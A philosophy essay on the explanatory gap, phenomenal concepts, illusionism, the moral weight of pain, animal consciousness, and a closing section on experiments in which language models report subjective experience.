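Frankish makes a claim similar to Dennett's. He says that if we knew everything about people's sensory states, the effects of those states and people's introspective access to them, we could not clearly imagine a creature that shared all these features but lacked an inner life like ours. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because Frankish defines an inner life functionally, so any such creature would have one by definition. A realist can accept this and reply that their question was about felt qualities.

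### Identities without an explanation

Other physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable but think Levine's question has no answer because it needs none. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, imagine two groups of future historians, one studying Mark Twain and the other Samuel Clemens. When the groups compare notes, they are astonished that the same things happened to both men. Once they learn that Twain was Clemens, they have no coincidence left to explain, and it would be odd to ask *why* Twain was Clemens. Similarly, if pain is a certain brain process, we can ask for evidence that it is, but not why the process comes with pain.

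Identities in general need no explanation, but we still have to show that a feeling and a brain process are identical. Historians could use letters and witnesses to establish that Twain was Clemens, and we accept that heat is molecular motion because molecular motion explains everything heat does. With pain, we observe only that a feeling and a brain process occur together, which we would also observe if a law of nature linked two different things. A physicalist can still argue that the identity is simpler, and that it explains how pain can affect behaviour. These are good reasons, but they have little to do with self-monitoring. If identities need no explanation, one could identify the look of red with activity in visual area V4 and leave out the monitor. The monitor would then explain only why the identity is so hard to believe.

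Papineau discusses an argument that an identity between pain and a brain process would be unlike any ordinary identity. If the clear liquid in our rivers had turned out not to be H₂O, the word "water" would have referred to something else, so we need chemistry to learn what water is. But it makes little sense to say that "pain" might have turned out to refer to something other than pain. We seem to know what we mean by "pain" without doing any research, so we should be able to work out by reasoning alone whether pain is a particular kind of neural activity. Because we can't, opponents of physicalism conclude that pain is not neural activity.

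The same contrast supports the second premise of the zombie argument. *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* recommends reasoning from what is conceivable to what is possible, and then to what exists. People who try to conceive of water without H₂O do conceive of something possible, a world with a different liquid in its rivers. If people who conceive of zombies are also conceiving of something possible, it must be a world without experience, because anything that felt like experience would *be* experience.

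Papineau doubts that the identity of pain with a brain process would be so unusual. "Cicero is Tully" also seems to be a necessary truth that we can learn only from evidence, and nobody fixes the reference of either name by a description such as "the liquid in our rivers". But he grants the point for the sake of argument and replies that our concepts of experience are themselves peculiar, so we should expect identities that involve them to be peculiar too.

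### A gap between concepts

This reply belongs to the phenomenal concept strategy. Phenomenal concepts are those we use to think about an experience by having it or recalling it, rather than by describing its causes or the neurons involved. According to *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, however much physical and functional information we have, we can always intelligibly think that all of it might be true while the feel of the experience is missing. Defenders of the strategy say this is a fact about our concepts and would be true even if the feel were physical.

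They disagree about what makes these concepts special. The philosopher Brian Loar thought they were concepts for recognising something as "one of those", much as people can recognise a kind of cactus without knowing any botany. John Perry and others compared them with words like "now". Someone could know the entire history of the universe and still not know what time it is, although the current time is not an extra fact missing from that history. Papineau once proposed that these concepts quote the experiences they refer to, and Balog has a similar view.

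Chalmers has a good argument against the comparison with "now". Suppose Mary knows every physical fact but doesn't know that *this* state, the one she is in, is state 47. An outside observer who also knows them all can't share her ignorance, because the observer knows that Mary is in state 47. But the observer can still be ignorant of what red looks like to Mary, just as she was in her room. So when she first sees red, she must learn more than which state "this" picks out.

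### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers also argues that no version of the strategy can succeed. Let C be the claim that people's concepts have whatever special feature the strategy proposes. Let E describe our epistemic situation, including that our beliefs about our experiences are true and justified. P is again the complete physical description of the world. For the strategy to succeed, P must explain C, and C must explain E.

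1. P & ¬E is conceivable.
2. If so, then either P & ¬C or C & ¬E is conceivable.
3. If P & ¬C is conceivable, then P does not explain C.
4. If C & ¬E is conceivable, then C does not explain E.
5. So either P does not explain C, or C does not explain E.

According to the first premise, we can conceive of zombies who do not share our epistemic situation. They say and believe that they are conscious, but their beliefs are false or less well justified than ours. The second premise holds because such a zombie either has the special feature or lacks it. If it lacks the feature, a complete physical description leaves open whether people have it, which creates a new explanatory gap. If it has the feature, the feature is not enough to give anyone the knowledge we have. Chalmers illustrates this with Zombie Mary. When she leaves her room, she can learn to sort red things from green ones and think "I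 am in this state now", but she doesn't find out what red looks like.

He then asks what an engineer would expect from a concept that quotes an experience. Suppose the engineer builds a system with a representation of the form "That state: N", where N is one of the system's own neural states. If the engineer replaced N with a different state, M, that has the same causes and effects, we would not expect the system to notice, so the quotation gives it no knowledge of what N is like in itself. The result may be different if N is a felt experience, but then the engineer has assumed experience instead of explaining it.

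One response is that zombies do share our epistemic situation, because what they say about being "conscious" is true of some state of their own, which Chalmers calls "schmenomenal". He thinks Papineau's account implies something like this for zombies made of silicon. Chalmers replies that when we conceive of a zombie, we imagine a creature with a far poorer inner life than ours, or none, rather than one with a different inner life that it knows just as well. Murillo-Lara objects that zombies, by definition, lack a kind of mental state that we have. If sharing our epistemic situation requires having all our psychological attributes, zombies can't be used to test what explains that situation.

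Balog replies that we can describe the special feature in two ways, which she thinks pick out the same fact. In physical terms, one neural state forms part of another that represents it. In phenomenal terms, my concept of excitement contains my excitement. The physical description follows from P but doesn't mention feelings, so it cannot explain why they puzzle us. The phenomenal description does explain this, but we cannot derive it from P, for the same reason that we cannot derive the excitement itself. She therefore thinks the dilemma is only the original gap again. To conclude that the feature is not physical, Chalmers would have to infer what is possible from what is conceivable, and she rejects that inference. She calls the result a stalemate, in which each side can defend its view if granted one assumption that the other denies.

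This seems to be a sound defence of physicalism, since it shows that physicalists can accept the gap without contradicting themselves. But Balog says that the strategy explains why there is a gap and does not promise to close it. Someone who wants to know why excitement feels as it does will learn only why no physical theory can explain it. Frankish finds this unsatisfactory. He argues that if our concepts represented experiences as a bare "something", we would have no trouble believing that the something was physical. So he thinks they must represent experiences as having feels, which leaves the question of how a feel could be physical. He agrees that physicalists can accept the gap, but thinks others may prefer "an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality".

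Strong illusionists can escape the dilemma, as Chalmers acknowledged in his paper on the meta-problem. His argument is about whether C can explain why we have *true* beliefs about our experience, but illusionists think that many of these beliefs are false and need to explain only why we have them. Zombies are disposed to make the same judgments as we are, so it doesn't matter to illusionists if zombies have C too. Illusionists still have to find a feature that would produce these judgments. Chalmers points out that being able to recognise a cactus doesn't make it seem mysterious, and that thinking of something as "this state" suggests nothing about its nature.

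Weak illusionists have a harder time avoiding the hard problem. Even if they show that experience is not intrinsic, ineffable or non-physical, Chalmers thinks the problem remains, because it depends only on the fact that there is something it is like to be us, which they accept.

In his reply to that paper, Papineau notes that Chalmers had argued for more than twenty years that the gap exists because we cannot derive truths about experience from functional concepts by reasoning alone. But Chalmers himself compares experiences with beliefs, which don't seem mysterious in the same way, and our concepts of belief seem just as independent of our physical concepts. So the lack of a derivation can't by itself explain why experience *seems* mysterious, even if it makes experience hard to explain.

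### Mary and RoboMary

The phenomenal concept strategy gives a plausible account of Mary's case. On Papineau's version, the visual system needs a stored pattern, or "sensory template", to recognise or imagine red, and people normally acquire one only by seeing something red. For years, Mary has used scientific concepts to think about the experience of seeing red. Once she leaves her room and sees something red, she can also think of it as "THAT experience", a new way of thinking about something she already knew about. If human beings were born with the template, she could have done this in her room, and the thought experiment would not have seemed to count against physicalism.

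One could object that Mary can later truly think "I am not now having or imagining THAT experience", which should be impossible if she has to produce the experience, or an image of it, whenever she uses the concept. Papineau answers that she can create a separate mental file for what she has learned about the experience. The file originally depended on seeing red, but she can use it without seeing or imagining anything.

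Dennett instead denies that Mary learns anything. In his version of the story, her captors try to fool her by showing her a bright blue banana, and she spots the trick immediately. She knows exactly how blue and yellow things would physically affect her nervous system, so she can tell which effect has just occurred. Dennett thinks people find this incredible only because they imagine someone who knows a great deal, rather than someone who knows every physical fact.

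Dennett developed the idea in *What RoboMary Knows*. *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the collection that includes the essay, places it among the physicalist replies to the argument about Mary. Another reply is by Jackson himself, who has since become a physicalist. RoboMary is a robot whose model normally has colour vision, but she has black-and-white cameras. She learns how the other robots encode colours and writes a program that adds the right codes to her own camera images. When she gets colour cameras, nothing surprises her.

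Many readers will feel that RoboMary cheated by giving herself colour experiences, so Dennett locks the part of her system that stores colours, leaving it able to register only shades of grey. She then builds a detailed model of herself without the lock and shows the model a tomato. She compares the model's resulting state with her own and adjusts herself until the two match. She is now in the state that seeing red would have left her in, with all its effects on memory, expectation and reaction, but she has not entered the forbidden state of seeing red. When the lock comes off, she again has nothing to learn.

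A defender of the original argument can reply that RoboMary did not *deduce* what red looks like. She used her knowledge to change herself, much as a chemist might use a textbook to make a drug that causes people to see red, and then take it. Both sides agree that someone in the right state knows what red looks like, but they disagree about whether a person could work it out from the physical facts without getting into that state. Dennett also assumes that knowing what red looks like is just having the right dispositions, which a realist will not grant.

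Still, RoboMary weakens the case for an extra fact. She differs from Mary mainly in being able to rearrange her own memory at will. If that ability is enough to remove her ignorance, Mary's ignorance may result from a limitation of human brains, which cannot turn knowledge from books into sensory templates. Papineau reaches the same conclusion while accepting that Mary gains a new concept.

### Representing a quality that nothing has

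Strong illusionists deny that experience has felt qualities, so they don't have to explain them, but they do have to explain how introspection represents them. If nobody can explain in physical terms how a brain could represent phenomenal redness when nothing has ever been phenomenally red, strong illusionists have only moved the explanatory gap from felt qualities to the representation of them. In *Purple Haze* (2001), Levine doubted that anyone could explain why our thoughts about experience are so rich and specific unless those thoughts contain real phenomenal properties. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Against Illusionism* (2016), suspected that the illusion would be as hard to explain as experience itself.

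On a simple causal theory, a mental representation is about cats because cats cause it. If illusionists are right, this cannot work for phenomenal redness, because nothing has that property and so it cannot cause anything. Frankish considers two alternatives but finds neither attractive. Introspective concepts might be built out of simpler ones that do refer to something, as the concept of a unicorn combines those of a horse and a horn, or they might represent the property that *would* cause them if anything had it. Besides the two-part concepts described earlier, he suggests that a concept's role in the mind might fix its content. The concept of phenomenal redness would then get its content from the sensory states that trigger it, the other concepts it is connected to, and the reactions it produces. Balog calls this "little more than hand-waving".

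Chalmers is more optimistic about this part of the illusionist's task. On the labelling scheme described earlier, the brain marks colours, and perhaps its own states, as having basic qualities, which the philosopher Richard Hall calls "dummy properties". The brain needs no examples of these qualities, because it can represent an object as having *some* basic quality even if no such quality exists.

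This partly answers Levine's worry about richness. If each label gives a position on three colour scales, with 100 distinguishable steps on each, three numbers can represent a million (100³) different shades. It also explains how each representation can be specific without containing a sample of what it represents. But three numbers could just as well stand for a taste, so a critic can ask what makes these numbers represent *redness*. An illusionist could answer that they do so because of how the system uses them, for example in picking out ripe fruit, and that the further impression of a quality behind the numbers comes from the system treating each position as basic. But the realist was asking about that impression, and will not accept that it consists only in treating a position as basic.

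Whether the brain's representation of redness leaves a new explanatory gap depends on what gives a mental state its content. If the content comes from the state's causes, effects and connections to other states, then explaining that representation is one of Chalmers's easy problems, even though nobody has solved it. But if Chalmers is right that a zombie's beliefs about consciousness could not have exactly the same content as ours, illusionists cannot explain the content of introspection without appealing to the qualities they deny.

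In his 2018 paper, Chalmers says that illusionists need to explain how having a mind without phenomenal consciousness could be "like this". He thinks the explanation should ideally cover more than people's judgments and reactions, but it cannot cover experience, since illusionists deny that there is any. There may be nothing between the two to explain. As a more practical test, Frankish proposes building a detailed, well-supported theory of the illusion and seeing whether people who understand it still insist that a hard problem remains. The result might be hard to interpret, though, because if Kammerer is right about why people resist illusionism, many of them would go on insisting even if the theory were true.

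## Pain, moral value and which beings are conscious

If no pain has a felt quality, there may seem to be nothing wrong with causing it. Strawson writes that if illusionists are right, "no one has ever really caused anyone any pain", despite torture and genocide.

Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, answers that this misreads the view. Illusionists accept that people are in pain. They deny only that pain has an irreducibly subjective quality, much as Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures. A realist can still say that this quality is what makes pain bad.

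### The normative challenge

In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, Kammerer, himself an illusionist, describes an imaginary case that he thinks illusionists need to address. A man called Piotr wakes every night and spends an hour in the worst pain conceivable. He cannot move or speak, and by morning he has forgotten everything, with no effect on his later behaviour. Almost everyone judges that this hour is bad because of how it feels.

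Kammerer calls the principle behind this judgment Phenomenal Value. It holds that some phenomenal properties are enough by themselves to make a situation good or bad, or would be if anything had them. An illusionist can accept this, just as people who don't believe in dragons can agree that dragons would be frightening. A stronger principle, Exclusive Phenomenal Value, adds that nothing else has value in itself. Illusionists then have three options:

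- If they accept the stronger principle, they have to say that nothing in the world is good or bad in itself.
- If they accept only the weaker one, pain can be bad for other reasons, but probably less bad than people think.
- If they reject both, pain can be as bad as people think, but they must explain what makes it bad and why the principles seem so plausible.

The second option has its awkward consequence because Piotr's zombie twin has no phenomenal pain but wants just as desperately, in the functional sense, for his state to stop. If the twin's hour is bad, something functional makes it bad. The two hours could be equally bad only if the felt quality and the functional states each contributed exactly the same amount of badness, which Kammerer calls an "amazing coincidence". Without that coincidence, an illusionist who accepts Phenomenal Value should conclude that torture and factory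 farming are not quite as bad as they seemed.

Kammerer thinks the most promising replacement for pain's felt quality is a frustrated desire. People in pain want it to stop, and a masochist who enjoys a pain may be no worse off for it. But people care much more about conscious pain than about any unconscious pain that might occur in an anaesthetised patient. If both involve frustrated desires of some kind, an illusionist has to explain why conscious pain matters so much more.

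### What makes pain bad

Frankish chooses the third option. He argues that people imagine Piotr by remembering a terrible pain, making it worse, and adding the thought that no functional description could capture it. If illusionism is true, the pain they remember was a functional state all along, so they are imagining Piotr in the same state as his twin. On that assumption, it is no coincidence that the two hours are equally bad. Frankish says the twin seems better off only because people think of him in a few broad terms, such as "desire" and "judgment", instead of remembering a pain.

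Frankish then changes the thought experiment so that Piotr's pain is purely phenomenal, which means removing every reaction to it as well as the outward behaviour. Piotr has no racing heart, no fear, no wish for relief and no trouble thinking about something pleasant, and he doesn't even believe that he is in pain. Frankish cannot imagine that this state would still be excruciating, and he concludes that pain is bad because of the reactions. This also suggests an answer about the anaesthetised patient, who has presumably lost most of these reactions.

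The argument works well against anyone who thinks the feel of pain is separate from everything pain does, but less well against a physicalist realist who thinks the feel partly consists in those reactions. Such a realist can deny that the reactions could be subtracted without changing the feel. Some readers will also ask why a set of changes in attention and motivation should be bad in itself, though a realist who says pain is bad because it feels awful has not explained much more.

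Frankish credits Leonard Dung with a closely related reply. Dung has also defended the moral importance of phenomenal consciousness against a separate argument by Kammerer about how we know that pain is bad. Kammerer argues that people are sure of it because introspection seems to reveal it, but strong and weak illusionists agree that introspection misleads us about experience. *Sentientism still under threat* (Kammerer 2024) reports Dung's reply that introspection is reliable about some things, such as whether one is in pain or smelling hot chocolate. Dung thinks the judgment that pain is bad is also reliable, because it takes no position on whether pain is physical.

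Kammerer replies that people think this judgment is beyond doubt, not merely reliable. One mistake in the Bible is a problem for someone who believes it is infallible, but not for someone who believes only that it contains some historical truth. He also argues that Dung's claim is too weak. Dung holds that phenomenal consciousness sometimes contributes to value, while Kammerer denies that it contributes more than the most similar non-phenomenal states would.

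Kammerer seems right that we must give up the certainty that pain is bad. But his argument is compatible with ordinary confidence that pain is bad, which is enough to oppose torture. The argument makes more difference when people use consciousness to decide which animals matter.

### Would belief in illusionism make people care less?

Balog worries about how believing illusionism would affect people. She imagines Zombie-Mary, a superintelligent being without feelings who sees a road accident and has no "gut reaction" to it. Balog argues that Zombie-Mary could know all the biology of pain without understanding that pain is bad, because we understand suffering through our own experience of it. If illusionists are right, we are all in Zombie-Mary's position. Balog also cites a study by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), which found that the more people think a creature can have experiences, the more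 they want to avoid harming it. She infers that illusionism might reduce empathy.

The study gives this only indirect support, because an illusionist can believe as firmly as anyone that an injured dog is in pain. The thought experiment is also less clear than it looks, because Balog describes Zombie-Mary as a physical duplicate of the scientist Mary, so she would turn pale and rush to help if Mary would. Frankish would say that she has a gut reaction. He compares people's picture of their inner lives with the icons on a laptop screen, which remain useful even to people who know that the icons simplify what the machine is doing. Balog's concern is more plausible for people who hear only the slogan that consciousness is an illusion and conclude that nobody suffers.

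### Animals and infants under each mechanism

Kammerer quotes an example from Luke Muehlhauser that shows why the mechanism might matter morally. Muehlhauser sprains his ankle playing soccer, notices nothing for five seconds, and then feels a rush of pain. He hopes nothing like that rush happens to fish, but if fish have only what came before it, he is not sure he cares. He was describing an intuition, not his considered view. The theories discussed earlier disagree about what the rush has that the first five seconds lack, and so about which animals have it.

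In *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*, Rosenthal (2025) argues that his higher-order theory does not exclude most animals from being conscious, although such theories are often thought to. An infant has to learn that the sight of its mother's face goes with the sound of her voice. Rosenthal thinks it can register this only by having simple thoughts about the two sensations, and on his theory such thoughts make the sensations conscious. Animals face the same task, so he expects very many of them to have conscious sensations. But he thinks people become aware of their thoughts by learning to talk about them, so neither animals nor infants who cannot yet speak have conscious thoughts.

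This has the same problem as Gennaro's proposal about animals, since the infant's thoughts might be about the face and the voice rather than the sensations. Rosenthal replies that infants have no access to things apart from the sensations those things cause, but access to a face through a sensation does not require a thought about the sensation.

Rosenthal also wants experimental evidence. Dennett, who thought that animals are probably never in conscious states, pointed out that an animal trained to press a button may only be giving a conditioned response. Rosenthal therefore recommends testing for *un*conscious perception. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig (1995) studied three macaques that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side. The monkeys touched a screen to show where a stimulus was, and on some trials they could also touch a spot that meant "nothing there". When a stimulus appeared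 in the blind half of their visual field, they chose "nothing there" whenever they could, but often located the stimulus correctly when they didn't have that option. They never chose "nothing there" for stimuli in the normal half, so Rosenthal infers that they saw those consciously.

This is good evidence that the two halves differ. As with human blindsight, though, first-order theories can also explain the difference, and a signal too weak to count as a stimulus might produce it.

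The table compares four mechanisms. The entries on infants for Graziano and Humphrey, and on fish for Rosenthal and Graziano, are inferences from their theories.

| Mechanism | Mammals and birds | Fish | Human infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order thoughts (Rosenthal) | Many have conscious sensations, but not conscious thoughts | Conscious sensations if they have thoughts linking one sense to another | Conscious sensations, but no conscious thoughts before language |
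| Attention schema (Graziano) | Most probably have one | Have one if they can direct their own attention | Have one once they can direct their own attention |
| Feedback loops (Humphrey) | Sentient | Not sentient | Sentient once the loops have formed |
| Reactive dispositions (Frankish) | Each species has its own pattern of sensitivities and reactions | A different pattern, with no yes-or-no answer | Reactions to harm count without any introspection |

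Frankish thinks conscious experience consists in a creature's reactions, and that monitoring those reactions only leads some creatures to believe in a special inner quality. A fish without an attention schema would lack that belief, but it might still be in a state that captures its attention and that it struggles to escape. We can therefore use a theory of why people believe in qualia to work out which animals could share the belief, but we need a further argument to conclude that only those animals matter. Introspection can still change how much a creature suffers overall, since a person can worry about what a pain means or take comfort from knowing it will soon be over.

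Rosenthal reaches a similar practical conclusion from a realist theory. He thinks conscious pain is worse than unconscious pain, but that unconscious pain would still disrupt an animal's life and the animal would want it to stop. So he thinks the ethical treatment of animals should not depend on whether their mental states are conscious.

### Is there a first conscious animal?

Frankish argues that realists need a sharp line between creatures with felt qualities and creatures without them. If a felt quality is either present or absent, then at some point in evolution a creature with none had offspring with a little, and every embryo must cross the same line at some moment in its growth. Strong illusionists think no such quality ever appeared. In their view, sensitivity, learning, fear and self-monitoring developed by degrees and in different combinations, and once we have described them there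 is no further fact about whether a creature was conscious. Frankish suggests mapping animals in a "consciousness space" with many dimensions, and asking how we should care about a creature rather than whether we should.

Some realists can also accept blurred boundaries. Kammerer's argument for this, which builds partly on work by the realist Papineau, runs as follows:

1. If introspection misdescribes experience, our concept of experience refers to whatever brain processes usually trigger it.
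2. In people, those processes have several important properties at once. They might, for example, make information widely available in the brain and also consist of a certain kind of activity in the frontal cortex.
3. Some animals and machines could have one of these properties without the other.
4. Nothing in our concept determines which property counts.
5. So in many cases there is no fact about whether such a being is conscious.

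Dung objects to the fourth step, arguing that our concept of consciousness includes the idea that consciousness is always definitely present or absent, and that this idea would help determine what the concept refers to. Kammerer answers with a story about identical twins who both introduce themselves as Bob. Someone who has met both may be convinced that Bob is a single person, but this conviction does not make "Bob" refer to one twin rather than the other.

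Kammerer concludes that a property so often indeterminate cannot have the special moral importance people give it. This last step is less secure. Desires might replace felt qualities as the basis of value, but they also come in degrees, and it may be just as unclear whether a simple animal has any. Vague boundaries make moral decisions harder whichever property we base them on, but they don't show that clear cases on either side are alike.

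### When a machine says it is conscious

In his paper on the meta-problem, Chalmers raised the possibility that an intelligent machine with a model of its own states would report being puzzled by its own consciousness. Such a report would be interesting if the machine had arrived at it independently. But language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings and argue about qualia, and developers then train them further on how to answer questions about themselves. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem, according to the forum post *Building Conscious\* AI*. Because of it, a model's denial that it is conscious is as hard to interpret as a claim that it is.

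In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (October 2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt tested seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. They told each model to "focus on any focus itself", stay with the present state and avoid abstract, third-person explanations. They then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. In three comparison conditions, the model answered the same question after writing about Roman history, after generating ideas about consciousness, or with no earlier task. Each model completed 50 trials per condition, and another language model judged whether each answer clearly reported an experience.

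After the self-referential instructions, five models reported an experience on every trial, and the other two did so on 96% and 66% of trials. Six of the seven almost never reported one in the comparison conditions. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, which reported an experience on every trial when given only the question, on 82% of trials in the Roman history condition, and on 22% after generating ideas about consciousness.

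To test whether the models were playing a role, Berg and colleagues gave the same instructions to an eighth model, Llama 3.3 70B, and altered its internal activity. When they suppressed features associated with deception and role-play, its responses contained claims to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials, compared with 16% when they amplified those features. If the claims were role-play, one would expect suppression to make them less common.

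This result is surprising, but the instructions may explain much of the first experiment. A typical denial begins by explaining what an AI language model is, the kind of third-person explanation the model had just been told to avoid. Berg and colleagues do not claim that the models are conscious, and they accept that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play. They add that telling a model to feed its output back into its input does not create feedback inside the network, where signals still travel in one direction for each piece of text. The loops in Humphrey's theory would therefore be missing.

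A realist can accept these findings and say they leave open whether the models feel anything. A strong illusionist would ask whether the reports come from self-monitoring. If the models are only repeating what people say, they have learned the vocabulary of the illusion without being under it. If a model did monitor its own states and misrepresent them as having special qualities, an illusionist should say that it is under the same illusion as we are. On Frankish's view, though, the illusion would not show that the model could suffer, because suffering would depend on whether it had anything like the reactions that make pain bad.

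Experimenters learn more from a model's report when they can check it against something they already know about the model's internal state. Berg and colleagues cite Lindsey (2025), who inserted concepts into models' internal activity and found that the models could detect and report them. A realist would count this as progress on one of Chalmers's easy problems. An illusionist could regard it as a possible first part of the mechanism that leads a system to judge that its experience has a quality no physical process could explain, but detecting a concept is still far from making that judgment.

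Judgments about which beings are conscious also depend heavily on the theory one starts from. *From cacophony to hierarchy* combines evidence about current language models with different degrees of confidence in the main theories of consciousness. Its illustrative assessments of whether the models have the capacity for consciousness range from below 0.01 to about 0.8. The paper presents this range as a measure of how sensitive the result is to the assumptions, not as an estimate of the probability.
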